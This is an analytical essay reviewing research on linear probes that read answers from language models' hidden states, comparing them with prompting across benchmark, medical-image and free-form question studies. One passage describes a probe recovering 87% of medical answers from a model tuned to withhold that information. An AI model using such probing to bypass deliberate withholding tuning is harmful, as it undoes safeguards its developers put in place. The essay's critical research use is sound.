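Training a probe on labelled questions avoids some of the problems that affected CCS. A word such as "Banana" can't mislead the probe unless it correlates with the right answers, and the labels determine which side means "true". But the comparison with prompting is less even, because the probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled questions while the prompted model usually gets none.

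*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, by Park, Pyun and Jo, is one of the broadest comparisons of this type. In the February 2026 version, which covers 11 datasets, the probe beats the model's own choice by an average of 4.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 6.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The median gains are smaller, at 2.5 and 3.9 points, because three of the datasets account for most of the total gain.

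### Two probes on the same hidden state

The questions have three or four options, so Park and colleagues use a probe with a separate set of weights for each position in the list. For position i it computes

score(i) = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

where h is the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The probe picks the position with the highest score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They train two such probes on every layer, a knowledge probe to identify the right option and a prediction probe to predict which option the model will choose.

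To select a layer, they first keep only the layers where the prediction probe is more than 85% accurate on a set of validation questions, then choose the one whose knowledge probe is most accurate on the same questions. The 85% rule excludes layers where the model's choice isn't visible yet. In Llama on TruthfulQA, for example, the knowledge probe improves steadily through the network, while the prediction probe lags behind and then improves sharply.

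The output baseline is a forced choice between the option labels. Models often favour one position in the list, so Park and colleagues show each question with its options in several orders, with the correct answer equally often in each position. They also try 32 prompt formats, which combine four instructions, two answer formats and four kinds of option label, and keep the one that spreads the model's choices most evenly. This works like calibration and needs no labelled questions. They choose the layer where the probe is most accurate, but they don't choose the prompt format by accuracy.

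Repeating the questions makes the test sets look larger than they are. ARC-Challenge has 7,032 test items, six times the 1,172 questions in its standard test set. GSM8K has 10,552, eight times its standard 1,319. The sizes of all the training, validation and test sets are also multiples of six or eight. This suggests that the researchers divided up the questions before reordering the options, which would keep copies of one question from appearing in both training and testing. The 2,208 test items for TruthfulQA probably come from 276 questions.

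### Gains on eleven datasets

GSM8K contains school maths problems, and the two BBH sets contain harder reasoning tasks. MMLU contains exam questions, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social stereotypes. The table gives the accuracy of the model's choice in per cent and the probe gain in percentage points.

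| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0 | +4.4 | 45.1 | +5.5 |
| BBH, language | 61.1 | +5.1 | 59.6 | +3.9 |
| MMLU humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU social sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
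| PubMedQA | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |

The knowledge probes outperform the models in 18 of the 22 comparisons in Park and colleagues' table, and five of those gains are below one point. The probes tie in two comparisons and do worse in two, so the table doesn't support Park and colleagues' claim that they "consistently" outperform the models. Leaving out TruthfulQA and the two BBQ sets reduces the average gain to 1.8 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama.

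The results are much clearer when separated by type of question than when averaged. Probes add almost nothing to accuracy on most tests of factual knowledge. A model that has learned a fact from biology or economics can usually pick the right option without a probe, and a probe can't find a fact the model hasn't learned. On the reasoning sets, the gains are between 2.5 and 5.5 points. Gains reach 9 points or more only on the tests of misconceptions and stereotypes, where the models often favour a tempting wrong answer.

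Qwen and its probe can have similar accuracy even when they often choose different answers. On GSM8K, they agree 60.3% of the time, but the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate. The probe correctly answers many of the questions Qwen misses, but it also makes many errors that Qwen doesn't. On ARC-Challenge, they choose the same option 98.5% of the time, so neither could be much more accurate than the other.

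This makes the GSM8K gain less certain than it would be with 10,552 independent test items. If the eight versions of a question contain no more information than one, the standard error could be as high as 1.7 points, and the 2.5-point gain would not be significant. The 21.3-point gain on TruthfulQA would still be significant under this pessimistic assumption, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

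Park and colleagues also measure how far the model's probabilities differ from the probe's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(model) × log(p(model) / p(probe))

The measure is zero when the two methods assign the same probability to every option. For Qwen, it is not much higher on BBQ's age questions (0.68), where the probe adds 9.3 points, than on ARC-Challenge (0.55), where the probe adds nothing. The measure evidently responds to differences in confidence even when both methods choose the same option, so it is a poor guide to how many answers a probe would correct.

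### Five models on two datasets

Park and colleagues tested three more models on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy of the model's choice, followed by the accuracy of the knowledge probe.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Gain | GSM8K | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 40.7 → 69.5 | +28.8 | 31.7 → 34.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 → 76.3 | +19.6 | 32.6 → 36.6 | +4.0 |
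| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 → 80.1 | +21.3 | 47.8 → 50.3 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 → 78.7 | +22.2 | 47.1 → 46.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 → 85.8 | +14.2 | 63.5 → 56.6 | −6.9 |

On TruthfulQA, the probe's gain is smallest for the most accurate model, but the probe removes a similar share of errors, between 45% and 52%, for all five models. More accurate models make fewer errors for the probe to correct, so a gain in points measured on a 2024 model would probably overstate the gain on a stronger one.

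On GSM8K, the probe falls behind the model's own answers as the models improve. Qwen3 14B answers 63.5% of the questions correctly, while its knowledge probe gets 56.6%. The probe may do worse because it reads an intermediate layer, where the model hasn't finished its calculation, or because a weighted sum of one hidden state can't express a multi-step solution. The multiple-choice format lowers accuracy on this dataset much more than using the probe does. Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.6% when it could write out an answer instead of choosing an option immediately.

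### What the labels may teach the probe

The largest single gain is on BBQ. A BBQ question might describe a grandfather and his grandson outside a shop and ask which of them was forgetful, with "undetermined" as the third option. That option is correct if the text gives no evidence either way.

Park and colleagues report that the model's answer was "undetermined" for only 13 to 27% of the questions, compared with 38 to 51% for the probe. They attribute these figures to Qwen, but the accuracies printed beside them (56.7 to 59.9% for the model) match Llama's results on TruthfulQA and BBQ's age questions in the table, so the rates are probably Llama's too.

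The probe therefore answered "undetermined" about 25 points more often than the model did. If most of these extra answers were correct, they would account for most of Llama's 29.3-point gain on the age questions. Park and colleagues suggest that the model detects that the text doesn't settle the question but tends to give a definite answer anyway. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned from the labels how often "undetermined" is correct.

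The simpler explanation can't fully account for the result. The fact that half the answers should be "undetermined" doesn't identify which half, so the probe must have distinguished the two groups fairly well to get 89.1% of its answers right. But the model's logits might distinguish them equally well. If the logit for "undetermined" were always 3 points too low compared with the other two options, the model would choose that option too rarely even if it ranked the questions perfectly, just as Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem.

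The precautions against position bias don't stop a model from avoiding the "undetermined" option. That option appears in every position, so a model can avoid it and still spread its choices evenly over the three positions. A fairer baseline would use the probe's labelled training questions to fit a single number, a constant added to the logit of the "undetermined" option wherever it appears. None of the baselines in the paper does this.

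BBQ's developers wrote question templates and filled in different people and groups, so many questions are nearly identical. Unless a researcher keeps all the questions from one template in either the training set or the test set, the probe may learn the template's answer in training and recognise it in testing.

TruthfulQA raises a related difficulty. Its questions are designed to elicit false answers, and many of the wrong options are familiar sayings or popular myths. After a few hundred labelled examples, a probe can learn to give lower scores to options that sound like myths, whereas an ordinary prompt includes no warning about them. Adding a warning might not remove the probe's advantage, since Laurito and colleagues found that instructing Mistral-7B to avoid common myths did not make its answers to similar questions more accurate. Testing the model with worked examples, or after fine-tuning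 on the same questions, would give a better idea of how much the labels contribute, but Park and colleagues report neither test.

The paper does report a transfer test, which suggests that the probes are quite specific to their datasets. The test used probes from one dataset to adjust Llama's answers on another, by the method described below, and measured how much more often the model then agreed with the knowledge probe. On BBQ's age questions, agreement rises by 15 to 22 points with probes from those same questions and by 5.7 points with probes from TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result was one of the better transfers, and the paper describes transferability overall as limited. If the probes had found a general direction for "the right option", they should have transferred better.

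### KAPPA: writing the probe's answer back into the model

Park and colleagues also developed a method called KAPPA, which changes the hidden state so that the model's choice follows the knowledge probe. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the hidden state h of the last token.
2. Calculate the scores that the knowledge probe and the prediction probe give to each option.
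3. Make the smallest change to h that moves the prediction scores to a target set by the knowledge scores.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed hidden state and read the model's choice as usual.

With a single prediction direction w, and leaving out the constant b, step 3 is

h′ = h + w × (target − w·h) / (w·w)

If h = (1, 2), the prediction direction is w = (2, 0) and the knowledge direction is (0, −1), then the prediction score is 2, which favours "Yes", and the knowledge score is −2, which favours "No". Moving the prediction score to a target of −2 changes h by (2, 0) × (−2 − 2) / 4 = (−2, 0), so h′ = (−1, 2). The prediction score is now −2. The knowledge score is still −2 because it depends only on the second number, which did not change.

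The formula for several options uses matrices but follows the same idea. KAPPA moves h only along the directions that the prediction probe reads. When the model writes a longer reply, KAPPA repeats the adjustment at every new token.

In the experiments, the target was not equal to the knowledge scores but 30 times as large when KAPPA changed one layer, and 10 times as large when it changed three or six. A weak preference in the knowledge probe therefore becomes a strong push on the model. The results for Llama, in per cent, are:

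| Dataset | Model alone | CAA | KAPPA, 1 layer | KAPPA, 3 layers | KAPPA, 6 layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| BBH, language | 59.6 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
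| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), an earlier method, also learns from labelled questions. It averages the difference between hidden states after right and wrong answers, then adds that average to every hidden state, whatever the question. KAPPA adapts its change to each question, and this works clearly better on Llama.

The paper's main reported improvement, 8.9 to 16.9 points on TruthfulQA and BBQ, is based on the best of the three KAPPA versions for each dataset. The best number of layers to change varies, and someone using the method would have to choose it without seeing the test results. On TruthfulQA, changing six layers instead of three reduces the improvement from 16.8 points to 8.8.

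KAPPA improved Qwen2.5 7B much less. Its best version raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 58.8% to 64.1%, although the probe it relied on scored 80.1%. With one layer it reached 60.6%, slightly less than CAA's 61.1%. Later layers may partly undo the change because they can still draw on earlier tokens, which KAPPA does not change.

For both models, the probe is more accurate than the adjusted model in nearly every case, so using the probe directly is better for someone who only wants correct answers to multiple-choice questions. KAPPA could have an advantage in free text, where a probe has no options to choose from, but the results there are modest. For Qwen2.5 7B, it raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed it on BBQ's age questions, and lowered it from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

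Park and colleagues take KAPPA's success as a sign that many errors occur because the model encodes the right answer but doesn't choose it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the model's choice responds to changes along the prediction directions. One would expect that from any direction that predicts the choice well, and KAPPA would presumably push the model towards wrong answers just as effectively if the targets were wrong. Something like this happened on GSM8K with Qwen3 14B. Changing one layer raised agreement with the knowledge probe from 63.5% to 73.8%, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 53.0% because the probe was less accurate than the model.

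### Medical images

Gains are similarly concentrated in *MedProb* (2026), where Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared three ways of getting answers from models that read images as well as text. Free-text prompting takes the option letter from a written reply. Option likelihood, a forced choice, picks the answer with the highest log-probability. The probe is a logistic regression on the last input token, which they trained on 1,000 labelled questions from the same dataset, or 820 for VQA-RAD. Neither form of prompting received labels.

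They ran all three on LLaVA-V0-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen3-VL-8B. These are the averages over the three models, in per cent, with the gains calculated before rounding:

| Dataset | Free text | Option likelihood | Probe | Gain over option likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH-VQA | 56.1 | 58.4 | 85.7 | +27.3 |
| SLAKE | 64.0 | 67.9 | 78.2 | +10.2 |
| VQA-RAD | 59.3 | 66.9 | 72.1 | +5.2 |
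| All three | 59.8 | 64.4 | 78.6 | +14.2 |

Scoring answers by option likelihood instead of free text raises accuracy by 4.6 points, and the probe adds another 14.2. Nourbakhsh and colleagues correctly say that this gap is far too large to result from problems with free text. But its size depends on PATH-VQA, and without that dataset the probe's average gain over option likelihood is 7.7 points.

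The probe's gains over free text were significant under McNemar's test in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and all eight would remain significant after a correction for nine tests. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on VQA-RAD, where the probe led by 5.1 points (95% interval −0.4 to 11.0). However, free text is the weaker baseline. Against option likelihood, the probe's lead on VQA-RAD is only 3.3 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. With 263 test questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

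#### Why PATH-VQA stands out

The PATH-VQA test consists of yes/no questions, with roughly equal numbers of each answer. Choosing the answer that LLaVA rates as more likely gives 45.8% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not calibrate these likelihoods, so a strong bias towards one answer could account for some of the 27-point gap.

The labels also seem to matter a great deal. Probes had their largest gain over plain prompting on PATH-VQA, but it is also the only dataset where they had no clear gain over fine-tuning, which learns from labels too.

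It isn't obvious what the probe learns from the labelled training questions. On SLAKE, a probe that saw black rectangles instead of images scored about 67%, compared with 82.4% for Llama and 84.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B with the real images, so the images clearly contributed. The image controls cover SLAKE and VQA-RAD but not PATH-VQA, where it would be most useful to know how well a probe could do from the wording of the questions alone.

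The probe needs few labels. With 50 training questions, all three models in this test exceeded 71% on PATH-VQA, and with 1,000 they gained about 12 more points. The eight general-purpose models in the main comparison scored between 54.6% and 62.8% with free-text prompting. A probe can learn a threshold or an obvious pattern in the questions from 50 examples, but not much medical knowledge. Most of the medical information must therefore come from the model, unless the probe is relying on such a pattern.

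#### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

If a probe reads out "the right answer" in a general sense, it should still work on a new medical dataset. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained probes on each of four datasets (the fourth was OmniMedVQA, which covers eight types of medical image) and tested them on the other datasets. InternVL3-1B gave the following results, in per cent:

| | PATH-VQA | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
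|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text prompting | 62.8 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 82.2 | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| Probe trained on PATH-VQA | | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Probe trained on SLAKE | 63.0 | | 58.9 |
| Probe trained on VQA-RAD | 61.4 | 75.2 | |
| Probe trained on OmniMedVQA | 55.4 | 72.3 | 61.6 |

Only one of the nine transferred probes beats the model's replies, and by only 0.2 points. For Qwen3-VL-2B, two of nine beat its replies, by 1.8 points each. LLaVA's transferred probes often beat its replies, but the accuracy of those replies is close to chance.

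The probe's advantage over prompting on InternVL3-1B and Qwen3-VL-2B nearly disappears without labelled questions from the dataset in use. This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone choosing between the two methods, because prompting needs no new training for a new kind of question, which makes the probe's gain much less useful. The result doesn't prove that the original probes relied on superficial patterns, since hidden states for microscope slides and chest X-rays may differ in many ways that a linear probe can't allow for.

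#### Other explanations for the errors

After reading 300 responses, Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that models often reach a wrong answer by writing plausible but false medical reasoning, which a probe avoids because it reads the hidden state before the model writes anything. Their own example fits this poorly because the model answers "yes" before describing the features that supposedly prove it, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. Option likelihood also involves no written reasoning, yet it closes only 4.6 points of the 18.8-point gap between free text and the probe.

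With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes on each of the last ten layers beat free-text prompting on all three datasets. On PATH-VQA, the probes scored between 80.4% and 82.8%, compared with 62.4% for the replies. The choice among these layers made little difference. The useful information is still present near the output, so its loss in late layers doesn't explain the replies' lower accuracy.

The order of the options explains some errors. With prompting, InternVL3-1B was 10.5 points more accurate when the right answer came first than when it came last, while its probe's accuracy changed by only 2.1 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the differences were below half a point with either method.

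Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried prompts with three worked examples. They label the results as probing, but the zero-shot figures in the same table match those for the prompted replies. If these are prompting results, the examples raised accuracy for three of the nine models, by up to 5.8 points, and lowered it for the other six. BioMed-Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 61.6% to 30.4% and scored only 12.2% on VQA-RAD, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

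Questions with four answer options are a harder test for the probe than yes-or-no questions. On 400 questions from OmniMedVQA, the probe's gain over prompting was 19 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 4 for InternVL3-1B and for MedVLThinker-3B, a model with medical training. The gain for one model evidently does not reliably predict the gain for another, even on the same questions.

Probing can also narrow the gap between models. Gemma-27B beats Gemma-4B by 12 points when both write their answers, but by only 2.5 points when probes trained on labelled questions predict the answers from the models' hidden states.

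### Larger probes, text judges and withheld answers

A probe can read more than one layer. In *InnerThoughts*, Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden states from all layers at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, this would mean 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 inputs. They report considerable improvements on difficult benchmarks.

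The comparison with ordinary prompting is uneven because the network learns from labelled questions and prompting doesn't. Chételat and colleagues also compare their method with supervised fine-tuning, which is more informative because fine-tuning learns from labels too. They describe their method as "sometimes comparable" to fine-tuning with a fraction of the computation. That is a good argument for using the method as a substitute for fine-tuning when computation is limited. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the answers, because a neural network with so many inputs has ample capacity to learn the task itself.

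Researchers have also used probes to judge text. A language model can be asked which of two pieces of writing is better, or a probe can predict the preference from the model's hidden states. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Maiya, Liu and colleagues on extracting preferences from language models found that linear probes consistently beat generated judgements across model families and datasets. The probes were compared with generated judgements, so labels could again explain some of their advantage. But unlike most of the medical probes, they still performed well when the type of text changed, so they are less likely to have learned only patterns specific to one dataset.

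*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (2025), a preprint, introduces PING, a software package that trains small probes on open models. Its probes match or exceed the accuracy of generated answers on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. This is roughly consistent with the small gains that Park and colleagues found on tests of knowledge.

The larger improvement is in calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 points too high. Expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence, and PING reduces it by up to 96%. Here too, the probes learn from labels, and the paper compares them with standard generation. A fair comparison would use the model's own probabilities, rescaled on the same labelled questions, which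 requires fitting only one or two numbers.

PING's most striking result comes from a model that its developers had tuned to withhold medical information. The model's generated answers scored zero on MedMCQA, and the probe recovered 87% of the lost performance. This is good evidence that the tuning had not erased the information, but random guessing would also have recovered part of the loss. If the model had scored 60% before the tuning, recovering 87% of that would mean a score of about 52%, while guessing among four options would score 25%, a recovery of 42%. The score of zero also reflects refusals more than wrong answers, so a forced choice between the four option letters might have recovered some of the loss without any training.

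## Free-form questions: choosing among sampled answers with a probe

Most questions people ask a language model don't come with a list of possible answers. A probe returns only a number for each hidden state, so the model has to generate the candidate answers. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, drawing each token at random according to its probability so that the replies differ. They then run the probe on each reply's hidden states and choose the reply with the highest score.

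In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give an example in which this works. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer. The counts in this table are real, but the scores are invented to show the calculation.

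| Answer | Samples | w·h + b | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caerleon | 29 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Blaenavon | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

A majority vote returns Caerleon. The probe method ignores the counts and returns Blaenavon, because 0.60 is higher than 0.35. Frequency still matters a little, because replies that give the same answer in different words have different hidden states, so a common wrong answer gets more chances at a high score. If the right answer never appears among the samples, no scoring method can choose it.

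### Answering, ranking and predicting success

Papers on this subject measure three different things, and a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another:

- Answering means returning one answer to each question. The measure is accuracy.
- Ranking means scoring right answers above wrong answers to the same question. The measure is the share of such pairs in the right order.
- Predicting success means estimating whether a reply is right, sometimes before the model has written it. The measure is usually the AUC over replies to many different questions.

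Only the first is directly comparable with the accuracy of prompting, and they can differ widely. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe that detects only difficulty would score every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1.

If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random from the twenty, the right one has the higher score 81% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and the wrong one has the higher score 1% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But the probe gives all ten answers to a question the same score, so it is useless for choosing among them.

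### Thirty samples per question

Orgad and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning. They let the models answer freely and trained a logistic regression to predict whether each answer was right.

The probe's performance depended heavily on which token it read. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. The best output score tested, the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, had an AUC of 0.75. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe's lead over this score was much smaller (0.83 versus 0.79).

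These figures measure how well a probe predicts success. To measure how accurately a probe answers questions, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and had the probe choose one. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy of greedy decoding (which always takes the most probable next token), a majority vote, and the probe, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
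| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63 / 67 / 71 | 55 / 57 / 70 | 77 / 77 / 79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69 / 71 / 73 | 89 / 91 / 91 | 75 / 76 / 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 / 65 / 62 | 25 / 49 / 60 | 69 / 62 / 83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 / 68 / 68 | 30 / 62 / 70 | 73 / 66 / 84 |

On average across the twelve cells, the probe beats greedy decoding by 11.7 points and the majority vote by 6.9. The majority vote is the fairer baseline because it uses the same 30 samples as the probe. However, the probe was trained on about 1,500 to 10,000 labelled examples per dataset, while the majority vote needs no labels.

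The probe's mean gain over the majority vote varies widely between datasets. It is less than one point on TriviaQA, the only one of the three that asks for open-ended facts. It is 8 points on the arithmetic problems and 12 on Winobias, where the task is to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. Winobias is close to a fixed-choice test, and many of its sentences go against gender stereotypes that models tend to follow. The probe could have learned from the labels to correct for that tendency.

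Orgad and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often the samples were right. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA questions where one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples but the right one appeared at least once. Choosing with the probe gave the right answer to 53% of these, compared with 11% for greedy decoding. The majority vote scored zero, as it must on questions selected this way. On questions where most but not all samples were right, the vote scored 99% and the probe 89%. Using the probe instead of the vote therefore corrects some answers but introduces errors in others. Someone using the method can't tell in advance which kind of question they have, since the sorting requires knowing the right answers.

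The probes also transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on nine others, counting any AUC below 0.5 as one minus its value. Most results were above 0.5, but few were better than the AUC of the output logits on the same questions. The exceptions were mainly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

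Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim that models "know" more than they output into something measurable. For each question, they take every pair of one right and one wrong candidate and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on the scoring method, so the same model can have a high K with one method and a low K with another. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

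average K from hidden states > highest average K from any output score + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance.

They tested three output scores: the total probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and P(True), which comes from asking the model in a second prompt whether the answer is correct. The table shows their example of Gemma 2 9B on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

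| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight. Its highest score is below one half, though, so as a yes/no classifier with the usual threshold it would reject every candidate, including both right ones. P(True) ties on one pair, which counts as a failure.

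In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The probe had a higher average K than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

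The 40% is a relative difference in K and doesn't mean that the probe answers 40% more questions correctly. If the best output score had a K of 0.50, a 40% gap would put the probe's K at 0.70.

A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because K, like the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. The probe's training on 2,000 labelled questions might explain part of it. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and only three were tested. A stronger test would use the same labels to fit a combination of the three scores, or to fine-tune the model to answer the P(True) prompt.

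Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and used that answer as the right example. They sampled the wrong example at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The right example was therefore usually the more probable one, so the probe could have learned to detect probability. It must have learned something else too, since it ranked answers better than probability did.

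### Answers the model never wrote

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list, the probe sometimes scored it above every wrong one. This happened on 9% of all questions, or 7.2% when counting only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The counts that Gekhman and colleagues give for the spouse questions imply more than 200 distinct candidates per question on average, so a random score would seldom rank the right one first. A more plausible worry is that the added answer differs from the others in some way unrelated to the question. For example, it is always the name of a real person or company, while some of the samples may be invented. This could be tested by adding an answer that is correct for a different question of the same type.

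### From better ranking to better answers

Much of the improvement in ranking disappears when the task is to answer. These are the accuracies in per cent when each method chooses from the 1,000 samples, with greedy decoding for comparison:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
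| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe gains 2.5 points over greedy decoding, which Gekhman and colleagues report as a 12% relative improvement, and 1.4 points over taking the most probable sample. The comparison leaves out P(True), the output score that ranks answers best, so the probe's gain over the best output method could be smaller than 1.4 points.

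Gemma had the largest gap in ranking (57%) but the smallest gain in accuracy over choosing the most probable answer (0.5 points). Llama had the smallest gap in ranking but gained 1.8 points. One reason is that K measures ranking across all pairs of right and wrong answers, while accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer. If a right answer outscores 190 of 200 wrong ones, K is 0.95, but ten wrong answers still rank above it.

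Sampling also limits accuracy. Even a perfect scorer would reach only 44.3%, because the samples for the other questions contain no correct answer. Adding the correct answer to the samples raises the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict success before the model writes anything. They took the hidden state at the end of the question, averaged it separately over questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction:

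w = average(correct) − average(incorrect)

Such a probe gives one score per question, so it can't choose between sampled answers such as Caerleon and Blaenavon. It could help decide when to withhold an answer or pass the question to a stronger model, though.

The tests covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared the probe with two alternatives. The first was to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The second was a classifier that predicted the model's success from an OpenAI embedding of the question (a list of numbers that represents the text), without using the model's hidden states. The probe and the classifier were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives AUCs, averaged here over the six models.

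| Test questions | Probe | Question classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the question classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a large part of the signal there is how hard the question is. On most of the other datasets, the probe was clearly better, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the particular model's chances of answering correctly that isn't in the wording of the question. There were exceptions, such as simple arithmetic with Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence had an AUC of 0.91 and the probe had 0.84.

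The probe failed on GSM8K, the school maths problems, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and mathematical success correspond to different directions in the hidden states. But the same probe did well on simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps. Probes trained on each dataset's own questions, including GSM8K's, made reasonable predictions, so the failure was also one of transfer.

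### Earlier evidence on confidence

Candidate scoring also works with only two candidates. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, an early study of this case, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined where a probe's advantage comes from. They trained linear probes on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now very old, to classify question–answer pairs as right or wrong, and compared the probes with the answers that the models rated more likely. Each cell gives the accuracy of the model's answer, then the probe's, in per cent.

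| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.8 → 62.9 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 51.1 → 63.5 |
| GPT-J | 61.8 → 62.5 | 84.1 → 88.6 | 50.4 → 71.0 |

SciQ contains science questions and CREAK contains true and false claims. On BoolQ, neither method does much better than always giving the more common answer.

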